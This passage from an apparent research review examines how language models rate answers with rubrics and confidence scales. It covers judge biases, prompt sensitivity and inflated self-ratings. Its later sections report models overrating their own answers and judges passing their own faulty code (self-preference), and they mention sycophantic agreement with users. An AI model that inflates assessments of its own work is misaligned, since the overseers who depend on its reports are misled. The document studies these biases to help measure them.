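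GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4, but to only 22 that people had scored 5. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the model can give the top score but tends not to when it is deserved. A simpler reading is that GPT-5 did not distinguish fours from fives the way the human scorers did. A general tendency to avoid fives would have made them rarer at both levels, but would not have made them as common at level 4 as at level 5. The examples showed the model where people drew the line and raised its accuracy at level 5 from 22 to 52 percent, which supports this reading.

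The tendency extends beyond clinical images to essay grading. In *MAGIC* (2025), models gave scores near the middle of the range, while people used more of it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a different bias. On six of seven datasets with ordered levels, all three language models in the main comparison gave lower average ratings than people did.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found that judges agreed with one another more than with people on all seven datasets. On HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the judges read identical criteria, but the people had worked from each dataset's original instructions. The researchers suggest that human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions. A shared description can evidently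 lead models to similar ratings without making those ratings match the standard the user cares about.

These biases do not apply directly to self-ratings, which tend to cluster near the top of the scale. But the clock drawings show that a model may not be able to tell from a description where one level ends and the next begins. For self-ratings, the equivalent of the 30 scored drawings would be a selection of the model's earlier answers, and someone would first have to assign each answer the level it deserved.

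### Describing levels for a model's own answer

A model rating its own answer normally has no reference answer, so it lacks the part of the rubric that helped Lin's judges most. Its situation is closest to that of the judges who saw only a question and an answer, and those judges gave inflated scores.

The exceptions in Lin's study suggest a partial substitute for an official answer. Judges graded the mathematics question well without one because they could work out the answer themselves. A model can likewise solve its own problem again by a different method and compare the results. The level descriptions can include such checks, but many contain something quite different.

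Some descriptors refer to a feeling, such as "quite sure". They are easy to write and can be used with any question, but they don't specify what must be true for the level to apply. If a model selects "quite sure" for an answer that is wrong, it has not clearly misused the level.

A descriptor can state a frequency, such as "7 in 10 such answers are right". This gives the level a precise meaning, and graded answers can show whether the model applies it correctly. But it is also a percentage written in words, so it may bring back some of the habits that models have with numbers. The harder problem is that "such answers" doesn't specify which group of questions to use. A model might be right on 9 in 10 history questions but only 4 in 10 questions about the exact year a canal opened. Even if the descriptor specified the group, the model would need accurate information about its own record on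 it.

Level descriptors can also be based on evidence, as in "a second method gave the same result". A reader can check this for a single answer if the model shows its work. However, such a descriptor doesn't give a probability, and for some questions there is little evidence to describe. If a model is asked what year the Suez Canal opened, recalling the date twice hardly counts as a second method, although looking it up would.

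Here is an untested illustration of an evidence-based rubric for multiplication problems:

> Check your answer and show each check. If any check conflicts with the answer, choose level 1. Otherwise choose the highest level that applies.
>
> 1. Contradicted: at least one check conflicts with the answer.
> 2. Unchecked: you made no check.
> 3. One quick check: either a rough estimate or the last digit fits the answer.
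> 4. Two quick checks: a rough estimate and the last digit both fit the answer.
> 5. Recalculated: a full calculation by a different method gives the same answer.

Suppose a model adds 47 × 80 and 47 × 6 and answers that 47 × 86 = 4,042. It then checks the answer by a second method, 50 × 86 − 3 × 86 = 4,300 − 258 = 4,042. The two methods agree, so the answer, which is correct, belongs at level 5.

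For another problem, the model answers that 38 × 67 = 2,646. It estimates 40 × 67 = 2,680, which should be slightly too high, and notes that the last digit should be 6 because 8 × 7 = 56. The answer passes both checks, so it belongs at level 4. But it is wrong because the model made an addition error of 100, which neither check is precise enough to catch. A full recalculation gives 38 × 70 − 38 × 3 = 2,660 − 114 = 2,546, which would move the answer to level 1.

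The second example shows why the levels need testing before anyone treats them as degrees of confidence. The accuracy of level 4 answers depends on which mistakes the model tends to make. When problems differ in difficulty, an answer at a higher level can also be less likely to be correct than one at a lower level. An unchecked answer to 3 × 4 is at level 2 but is almost certainly right, while a product of two eight-digit numbers can pass both quick checks and still be wrong. On a mixture of easy and hard problems, these levels might rank answers worse than an ordinary confidence score.

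The model may also choose a level first and then report checks that fit it. The National Research Council raises a similar concern about supervisors. Research suggests that they remember employees by general traits such as initiative, so when a form asks about specific behavior, they may reconstruct it from their overall impression. Asking the model to show each check before it states a level makes checks fitted to a level easier to detect, and a program can verify any arithmetic.

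Doing the checks could also improve any rating, so a fair comparison would have the model do the same checks before giving a score from 0 to 100. Otherwise, a better result for the rubric could come from the checks rather than the levels.

### Splitting the judgment into several ratings

The arithmetic rubric combines several questions into one level, though a prompt could ask them separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric holistic if it produces one overall judgment, analytic if it scores several qualities separately, and atomic if it breaks the judgment into yes-or-no questions. Work on judges has moved toward the analytic and atomic forms. For self-ratings, the main evidence comes from the large experiment by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, although it used undefined numbers instead of described levels.

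Twelve models attempted 38 tasks from eight areas, including coding, science and moral judgment. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven qualities. Three concerned competence: the effort the task took, the model's understanding of it, and its ability to do it. Three others were pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. The models always rated confidence last, so that it would not influence the other ratings. The prompt defined none of these terms, and it is unclear what pleasantness or self-esteem should mean for a language model.

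For most models, effort or ability predicted wrong answers better than confidence did, with high effort indicating a likely mistake. On the standard tasks, the best quality for each model beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points of AUROC among commercial models and 8.4 among open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of seven qualities for each model after seeing the results.

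In a comparison on fewer tasks, a plain ability rating also matched confidence ratings from more elaborate prompts. For GPT-5.2 mini, the ability rating had an AUROC of 0.89. The confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.88 when the model rated each step of its reasoning, and 0.89 when it listed four possible answers with a confidence for each.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether effort was only a proxy for the difficulty of the question or the length of the answer. Effort remained useful after they controlled for prompt length, answer length and outside ratings of difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings did not depend only on the task.

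Effort was also better calibrated than confidence, but this result is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how the researchers turned effort ratings into estimates of success. The six main models also got only 27 to 52 percent of the hard tasks right, which favors any rating near the middle of the scale. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a similar explanation for the good calibration of some pleasantness ratings. The AUROC results are therefore better evidence for effort than the calibration results.

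Averaging the seven ratings for each answer made predictions worse. The table shows how different ways of combining the ratings changed AUROC compared with confidence alone.

| Models and tasks | Plain average | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, standard | −0.121 | +0.033 | +0.053 |
| Commercial, hard | −0.110 | +0.082 | +0.107 |
| Open, standard | −0.068 | +0.092 | +0.107 |
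| Open, hard | −0.100 | +0.147 | +0.169 |

A plain average gives pleasantness as much weight as effort, although pleasantness is a weak indicator of whether the answer is right. Random forests and gradient boosting learn from graded answers which ratings to rely on and how to combine them. They did better than confidence in all four groups, but the gains for the three commercial models on standard tasks were small and varied considerably between models.

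The need for graded answers limits how useful this is. Someone who adds up the scores from a rubric with several criteria is choosing the weights without evidence, and the results suggest that this can be worse than asking a single question. Without graded answers, asking about effort alone is the better choice for most models.

The best single quality to rate also depends on the task. Effort was most often the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability did better on factual recall. This makes sense because difficulty with a proof can show up as effort, but recalling a wrong date may take no more effort than recalling the right one. Evidence-based descriptors are also less useful for recall, because a recalled date has no steps to check, unlike a calculation.

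Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked six models to reflect before answering a hard question and to abstain if they thought they would fail. The benefit varied widely. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2 percent right when it had to answer every question. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2 percent right after reflecting on confidence, 39.4 percent after effort, and 41.5 percent after confidence, effort and ability together. None of these prompts raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Llama 3.3 70B was worse at deciding when to abstain after reflecting on effort (F1 score of 0.060) than on confidence (0.176). The criterion therefore needs testing on the model that will use it.

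## Stability when the prompt changes

A model's rating of the same answer can change when someone reruns the same prompt, rewords it, or renumbers or reorders the rubric's levels. To measure the effect of a new prompt, a researcher also has to run the old one twice, because ratings that vary between runs of an identical prompt will also vary when the prompt is reworded. This check is necessary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. In the first experiment below, two judges at that setting changed more than a third of their scores on one benchmark when the same prompt was rerun.

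Most of the experiments on changes to a rubric concern judges rather than self-ratings.

### Reversing the numbers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges follow a rubric's words or its numbers. Seven judges scored material from five benchmarks with a normal scale, where for example 5 meant "excellent", and with a reversed one, where 1 meant "excellent". The criteria stayed the same. The researchers then mapped each reversed score $s^{r}$ back to the normal scale:

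$$\tilde{s}^{r} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s^{r}$$

To map a score from a reversed five-level scale back to the original, subtract it from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. The mapped score matches the original score if the judge follows the wording of the levels, but a judge that writes 4 regardless of the wording gives a 4 on both scales, and the second 4 becomes a 2.

Each judge also scored everything again with the normal scale. The share of identical scores in the two normal runs is the repeat agreement, and the share that match between the normal and the mapped-back run is the reversal agreement. The excess disagreement is the difference between them:

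$$\text{excess} = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversal}}$$

It was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark and zero in the other. It was above 0.02, which Kim and colleagues treat as a practical threshold, in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the 95 percent interval was entirely above zero.

The table shows results for four of the judges on SummEval, a set of summaries that the judges rated for coherence, relevance and consistency with the source text.

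| Judge | Repeat agreement | Reversal agreement | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 have similar reversal agreement, and nearly one score in five changes for each judge when the scale's numbers are reversed. But gpt-5.4 changes about 14 percent of its scores even when the prompt stays the same, and the reversal adds only four percentage points. Gemma-4-31B nearly always repeats its scores when the prompt stays the same, so almost all of its changes come from the reversal. This difference has no practical importance for someone who has to combine scores from the two versions of the scale, since about the same share changes for either judge.

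The subtraction also tends to make noisy judges look less sensitive to the numbers than they are. Suppose two judges each score the same answer many times, and reversing the scale makes each give the higher level 20 percentage points more often.

| | Steady judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scale | always 4 | 4 and 5 equally often |
| Reversed scale, mapped back | 4 in 80%, 5 in 20% | 4 in 30%, 5 in 70% |
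| Repeat agreement, normal scale | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Repeat agreement, reversed scale | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Reversal agreement | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Excess disagreement | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Excess over the average of both repeat agreements | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The reversal affects both judges equally, but the usual excess is 0.20 for one and zero for the other. The measure in the last row, which also uses a repeat of the reversed scale, gives the same result for both. Kim and colleagues report this second measure for only one judge, gpt-4o-mini on SummEval. The excess there fell only slightly, from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points, so gpt-4o-mini is clearly sensitive to the numbers. The zero excess for gpt-5.4 on JudgeBench, a set of responses with objectively right or wrong answers, is less conclusive because the judge's repeat agreement there was only 0.733.

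Describing every level did not obviously help. The BiGGen-Bench rubrics describe each of five levels, while the JudgeBench and RewardBench prompts use words only for the two ends of the scale. The average excess across the seven judges was 0.082 on BiGGen-Bench, 0.056 on JudgeBench and 0.088 on RewardBench. These benchmarks differ in many other ways, which could hide a modest benefit from the descriptions.

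The criterion seemed to matter more. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when rating consistency, which they could check against the source text, and most affected when rating coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it can check its rating against something, though they note exceptions such as safety, which has fairly explicit criteria but was among the most affected qualities on BiGGen-Bench.

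JudgeBench comes closest to self-rating because the judges were told to work out their own answer before deciding whether a given answer was correct. Five judges had an excess of 0.044 or less, but the excess was 0.140 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.161 for gpt-4o-mini. A model rating its own answer might therefore be fairly insensitive to the numbering if it can solve the problem again.

One instruction in the prompts could have exaggerated the effect. The normal prompts tell the judge to give the top score, 5 or 10, only when it can hardly find a flaw, and a lower number otherwise. Kim and colleagues state that the reversed prompts differed only in the score scale, but they print just the normal versions. If this instruction was not also reversed, the reversed prompts contradicted themselves.

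### Averaging the two directions

Kim and colleagues propose using both scales and averaging the normal score with the mapped-back one. If a judge tends to write numbers half a level too high, the normal score is 0.5 too high and the mapped-back score is 0.5 too low, so the errors cancel in the average. If the judge is too generous, it picks too favorable a level on both scales, so the average is too high. For self-ratings, averaging could correct a preference for high numbers but not a preference for confident levels.

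The average agreed better with human ratings than a single normal score did in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. On the three benchmarks where judges identified the better of two responses, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations. But averaging any two scores can reduce noise, and it creates half levels that break some ties.

A fairer comparison uses two calls in every case. For four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks, Kim and colleagues compared a mixed pair, one normal and one reversed score, with two normal scores and with two reversed scores. The mixed pair did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. On RewardBench, for example, Gemma-4-31B was 2.84 percentage points more accurate with the mixed pair than with two normal scores, but only 0.19 points more accurate than with two reversed scores, a difference well within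 the margin of error. On SummEval, its mixed pair matched human judgments slightly less closely than two normal scores did.

The reversed scale is therefore more useful as a test than as a remedy. A large excess shows that the numbers affect the ratings. Averaging the two directions then avoids an arbitrary choice between them, but it requires twice as many queries, and there is little evidence that it produces better ratings than asking twice in the better direction.

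### The order and names of the levels

Changing a rubric's layout can alter scores even if every number keeps its meaning. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) started with a rubric that described five levels, listed from 1 to 5. They then reversed or shuffled the order of the levels, or replaced the numerals with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. In another version, they added a reference answer marked as deserving a 5. The table shows the share of BiGGen-Bench scores that differed from those given with the original rubric.

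| Judge | Best level first | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |

Li, Dou and colleagues conclude that the layout biases every judge and that stronger judges are more robust, but without a repeat of the original prompt, it is hard to tell how much of each figure is noise. On BiGGen-Bench, also at a temperature of 0, Kim and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B changed 3 percent of its scores on a repeat and gpt-5-mini changed 19 percent. Noise as large as gpt-5-mini's would be enough to explain GPT-4o's 17 and 18 percent. It would not explain why Qwen3-8B changed 46 percent of its scores when the best level came first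 but 31 percent when letters replaced numerals, since the same noise should affect both comparisons.

Most of the changes were small. When the rubric listed the best level first, the GPT-4o scores that changed moved by an average of 1.2 levels. The new scores also agreed with human scores about as well as the original ones did. On BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the original rubric, 0.584 with the best level first, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals.

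Based on results like these, Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional but orderly layouts, such as letters or a list with the best level first, and warn against random order. The evidence for this advice is mixed. Random order gave GPT-4o its highest correlation on BiGGen-Bench, 0.595, and Roman numerals generally lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models. It seems safer to choose one sensible layout, test it, and then keep it fixed.

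The reference answer changed many more scores for most judges, but it also gave them new information, and a reference marked 5 was among the best options for agreement with people. When the researchers used weaker reference answers marked 1, 2, 3 or 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to score the response close to the reference's mark. Including examples of middling answers in a rubric may therefore pull the ratings toward the middle.

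### A score already in the prompt

An earlier rating of the same answer can have a similar influence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number and listed a random "prior score" from 0 to just under 4.

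Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this extra information. The drop ranged from 0.025 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.706 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. With a passing score of 4, the share of passing texts fell by 22 percentage points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without any extra information, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 when it included the prior score and attempt number. Because those two details appeared together, the experiment can't show that the prior score alone caused the drop to 4.36. Changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference on this piece, but on a summary, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores when the prior score was higher.

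For that summary, Kapetanovic and colleagues told the judge to ignore the prior score, the attempt number and the mention of a revision. The size of the prior score then no longer mattered, but the total drop was still 0.46, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking the judge to reason through each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better in a separate test in which GPT-4.1 sorted company messages into three categories. Showing the model a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76 to 68 percent, but with the warning, accuracy was 74 percent whether or not the label was there.

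If a model rates an answer twice in one conversation, it sees its first rating before it gives the second, so the agreement between them may come partly from copying. The same problem arises if it uses a rubric first and a 0 to 100 scale second. Anyone measuring the stability of self-ratings should therefore collect each rating in a separate call that contains the question and the answer but no earlier rating.

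### Rewording the request

A rubric's wording can change while its levels and their numbers stay the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 11 judges grade student essays with a standard rubric and with a paraphrase of it, then ranked the judges from strictest to most lenient under each. In Portuguese, the two rankings were nearly the same, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89 (about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped places). In English, the correlation was only 0.56 (about 12 swapped pairs). A judge that seems strict with one English rubric may therefore not be strict with another that has the same meaning.

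Scores can shift even when the prompt stays fixed, because providers replace their models. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that average scores shifted in every pair. The largest shift was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, where the newer version scored the same Portuguese essays an average of 133 points lower on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts.

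Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) made an early comparison of self-rating prompts in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, testing 17 prompts on 11 models and ten datasets. Some prompts asked for a "confidence score" and others for the "probability that your answer is correct". The scales included percentages, decimals, the letters E to A, and five labels from "very low" to "very high".

For models with seven or eight billion parameters, asking for a probability improved the ratings most. Larger models did best with a prompt that added a fuller explanation and five examples to this wording, which lowered their average ECE to 0.07. Neither letters nor verbal labels gave the largest improvement for either group. The differences between prompts also helped explain why Tian and colleagues found fairly good calibration in 2023 while Xiong and colleagues found poor calibration. Tian's prompt produced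 better-calibrated ratings than Xiong's, especially with the larger models.

The models in Yang and colleagues' experiments gave the answer and the rating together, so a new prompt could change both. Each example in the prompts contained a confidence rating, such as 47 or 89 percent, and the smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, often repeated one of these numbers. The researchers discarded every reply whose rating matched an example. Average calibration also can't show whether individual ratings are stable, since two prompts can produce the same expected calibration error (ECE) but quite different ratings for particular answers.

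*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this kind of stability. Nine models answered 4,000 questions and then rated each answer with seven different prompts. Three asked for a probability on different ranges (0 to 1, 0 to 100 percent, and 0 to 10), and two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", either as a plain list or as lettered options. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, took the standard deviation of the seven ratings for each answer, averaged it over the answers, and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 1 means that each answer got the same rating under all seven prompts.

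The average score was 0.904, so the ratings of a typical answer had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. GPT-4o scored 0.945 and OLMo-2 7B only 0.751. Random ratings would score 0.728, so OLMo-2 7B's ratings were hardly steadier across prompts than random numbers.

When the researchers reworded only the request for the answer and kept the request for a confidence rating fixed, the average score rose to 0.968, so most of the variation came from the wording of the confidence request. Changing the range or the key word affected the ratings less than switching from numbers to phrases did, and smaller models had particular trouble with the lettered phrases.

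Some of the gap between numbers and phrases comes from converting the phrases to numbers. "Almost Certain" counted as 0.95, so a model that gave 100 percent in all five numeric prompts and picked the top phrase in the other two would score about 0.98, not 1. The printed "certainty" prompt asks for a number from 0 to 10, although the study describes it as using 0 to 1. If this is not a misprint, that prompt changed the range as well as the word.

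Dai and Wang's small test, mentioned earlier, looked at free numbers alone, and the 0.03 advantage of the 0 to 20 scale remained after two changes of wording. One change swapped the meanings of the two ends, which is the numeric equivalent of Kim and colleagues' reversed scale. It lowered GPT-5.2's efficiency ratio only slightly, so the model seems able to handle the swap. But the ratio summarizes a set of answers, so it can stay nearly constant even if many individual ratings change. The test also covered only one model and one dataset.

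None of the studies described here tests a rubric and a free numeric score with the same rewordings. *Calibration Is Not Enough* comes closest, but it treats switching between numbers and phrases as another prompt change, so it can't show whether phrase ratings are steadier than numeric ratings when only the wording around the scale changes.

To test this directly, one could record each answer first, then have the model rate it in both formats, using the same few wordings for each format and running every prompt at least twice. Exact agreement would be a poor measure of stability because ratings match by chance more often on the scale with fewer levels. An intraclass correlation or a rank correlation would make the comparison fairer.

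### Stable ratings that are wrong

A model that gives every answer the top level would pass any such test, and real self-ratings can be nearly that uniform. The table compares the stability scores from *Calibration Is Not Enough* with the AUROC of the same models' self-ratings.

| Model | Stability across prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.949 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 0.733 |
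| OLMo-2 32B | 0.925 | 0.506 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.751 | 0.606 |
| Random ratings | 0.728 | 0.489 |

Llama 3.3 70B and OLMo-2 32B were almost equally stable, but Llama's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, while OLMo-2 32B's did no better than chance. The much less stable OLMo-2 7B did better than OLMo-2 32B.

The same study also compared a model's ratings of different answers to one question. Answers with the same meaning received nearly identical ratings, as they should, but answers with different meanings often did too. In one example, GPT-4o gave every phrasing of the correct answer 0.90 and a wrong answer 0.95. On average, the models' ratings differed less between answers with different meanings than random ratings did, even after allowing for the variation among equivalent answers.

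Averaging repeated ratings removes random variation but leaves any consistent error in place. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the 12 judges met a common standard for reliability after scoring an essay once, and the other three needed only two attempts. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the nine, scored the Portuguese essays an average of 189 points below the human scores. Two trained people had graded each English essay, and even the best judge came closer to the human scores than the two people came to each other on only one of four sets.

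A prompt change that alters the ratings can also improve them. In Li, Dou and colleagues' experiment, adding a full-mark reference answer changed nearly half of GPT-4o's scores and brought them closer to human judgment. If a new rubric changes many of a model's self-ratings, comparing both sets of ratings with graded answers shows whether the new rubric is better.

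## Inflated ratings of the model's own work

Ratings can be stable and still be too high. People call this inflation, but the word covers three different problems. A model is overconfident if its average rating is higher than its share of correct answers. It gives itself extra credit if it rates an answer higher because the answer is its own. Its ratings crowd the top if most of them are at the highest level, whether or not the answers deserve it. Each of these three made-up models has only one of the problems:

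| Model | Correct answers | Average rating of its own answers | Average rating of the same answers from a user | Answers with the top rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75 | 75 | 0% |
| B | 70% | 70 | 55 | 0% |
| C | 99% | 99 | 99 | 95% |

Model A is overconfident by 25 points. Model B adds 15 points when rating its own answers but is well calibrated, so removing those points would make its ratings too low. Model C's ratings cluster near the top of the scale, which is fair because nearly all its answers are right.

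Real models often have more than one of these problems. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong, when a prompt simply asks for a percentage.

### How people rate their own work

Two often-cited reviews of human self-ratings, Mabe and West (1982) and Harris and Schaubroeck (1988), measured something closer to discrimination than to inflation. Mabe and West found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their performance, and Harris and Schaubroeck found 0.22 for work skills. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 such reviews, including these two, and also found an average of 0.29. People who rate themselves higher therefore perform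 only somewhat better, but these correlations would be the same if everyone added ten points to their own rating.

*Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009) is the better source on inflation itself. It compared employees' ratings of their own work with their supervisors' ratings. In 89 Western samples with 35,417 people, self-ratings were higher by 0.32 standard deviations. If both kinds of rating follow a normal curve with the same spread, the average self-rating is higher than about 63 percent of supervisors' ratings. The size of the difference depended partly on the scale's format. Supervisors can be wrong too, so the difference may not all be inflation.

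Several reviews suggest that the wording of the question matters. Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings tracked performance better when the question concerned a specific ability and when the task had an objective result. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which reviewed 67 studies of language learners, found that the correlation between self-assessment and performance varied with whether criteria were given and in what form. According to *Self-evaluations in adult education and training*, Mabe and West recommended instructions that emphasize comparison with other people over vague levels such as "above average".

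In *To rubric or not to rubric?*, Panadero and Romero (2014) compared self-scoring with and without a rubric. They had 218 student teachers in Barcelona read a text and draw a concept map of it. Two classes received a rubric before they started and later used it to score their own maps. The other two classes heard the criteria only after drawing their maps, and then scored them without a rubric. Experts scored both groups' maps with the same rubric.

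| | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average score | 14.63 | 11.69 |
| Average overestimate by students | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| Students' average self-score (calculated) | 14.96 | 13.04 |
| Standard deviation of the overestimates | 2.51 | 2.28 |
| Root-mean-square error of self-scores (calculated) | 2.53 | 2.65 |

The average overestimate was about three quarters smaller with the rubric. The maps of students who had the rubric were 2.9 points better than the other group's, while their self-scores were only about 1.9 points higher. However, the typical error in an individual student's self-score was almost the same in both groups.

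Even the smaller bias may not come from the rubric's effect on judgment. Earlier studies cited by Panadero and Romero found that weaker students overestimate themselves more, so better maps alone could have reduced the overestimate. The researchers also assigned whole classes, not individual students, to the two conditions. Finally, the rubric showed students what the experts would look for, but a rubric can't give the same help to a model judging whether its own factual answer is true.

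### The same answer from the model or the user

The ownership experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, described earlier, directly measured the extra credit that models give their own answers. The table shows how much higher each model's average confidence on MMLU was when an answer appeared as its own reply instead of the user's. The first column of results measures confidence as the probability the model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether the answer is correct.

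| Model | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Verbal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.081 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.195 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.070 | 0.354 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.312 | 0.121 | 0.273 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.158 | 0.321 | 0.198 |
| Average | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |

Labels rose by an average of 0.087 more than percentages, but with only six models, the margin of error is about 0.13 either way. The difference is therefore too uncertain to show that verbal scales make models rate their own work more generously.

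Percentages also had less room to rise. Each MMLU question has four options, so a model's ratings of the four should add up to 100 percent. The percentage ratings added up to about 243 percent when the options came from the user and 315 percent when they appeared as the model's own. The average rating of an option therefore rose from 61 to 79, or 46 percent of the way to 100.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not give the corresponding totals for labels, but their other results imply an average starting rating between 0.34 and 0.49. A rise of 0.268 from there covers 41 to 53 percent of the distance to the maximum. Relative to how far the ratings could rise, labels therefore inflated them about as much as percentages did. The larger rise in points still matters for a system that releases every answer above a fixed threshold.

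Llama 3.1 70B's average rating of its "own" options was at most 66 percent with percentages and 0.70 with labels. Both could have risen much further, so a lack of room does not explain the tiny effect. The probability of "true" rose by 0.110, so the model did treat the two cases differently, but its written ratings barely reflected this.

The researchers repeated the experiment with open-ended questions:

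| Questions | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Verbal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| GSM8K | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |

On each of the three open-ended sets, labels again rose more than percentages on average, but only by about 0.03. Labels rose more in 16 of all 24 combinations of model and question set, percentages rose more in seven, and one was a tie. Labels may therefore inflate a model's ratings of its own work slightly more than percentages do, but probably by much less than the multiple-choice results suggest.

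Some of the extra confidence may also be reasonable. The six models answer 58 to 83 percent of the MMLU questions correctly, so an option that a model chose is much more likely to be right than one picked at random. A model that mistakes the inserted reply for its own choice therefore has a reason to rate it higher. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly explain the extra confidence as the model trusting its own way of producing answers. This trust is misplaced in their experiment, because they inserted every option in turn, but it would be partly justified in normal use.

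The experiment could also understate how much extra credit a model gives its own work. Models tend to agree with users, which should raise their ratings of a user's answers and bring them closer to the ratings they give their own. The results show only the net effect of the two tendencies.

### Self-preference under rubrics

Researchers can test whether a model overrates its own work by changing the apparent author of a text, or by hiding the author and checking whether the model favors text it wrote. The tendency to favor its own text when the author is hidden, called self-preference, could arise because the model rates its own style more highly or because it makes the same mistakes when writing and judging.

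Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge their own and one another's outputs against yes-or-no criteria. On two of the benchmarks, a program can check every criterion. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests. They measured how often a judge passed a criterion that the output had failed. They divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

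On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because it rarely made mistakes. It judged 97 percent of the LiveCodeBench criteria correctly, and when a judge hardly ever passes other models' faulty code, a modest error rate on its own code produces a large ratio.

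A model's mistakes may also be hard for any judge to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the outputs by how often all the judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that contained relevant cases, so difficulty does not fully explain the ratio. But GPT-5 may misunderstand a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it judges it, which would raise the ratio even if the model had no preference for its own work. The rating is too high either way, so the cause makes little difference to someone who relies on it.

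HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has more subjective criteria, such as whether a reply communicates well. GPT-5 scored its own replies 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B almost 11 points too high. These figures already allow for each judge's general strictness. The clear pattern of self-favoring that Pombal and colleagues describe depends mainly on these two models. The other ten overrated themselves by only 0.1 points on average, and five of them scored themselves too low. The scores were compared with a majority vote of five models rather than the judgment of a panel of doctors.

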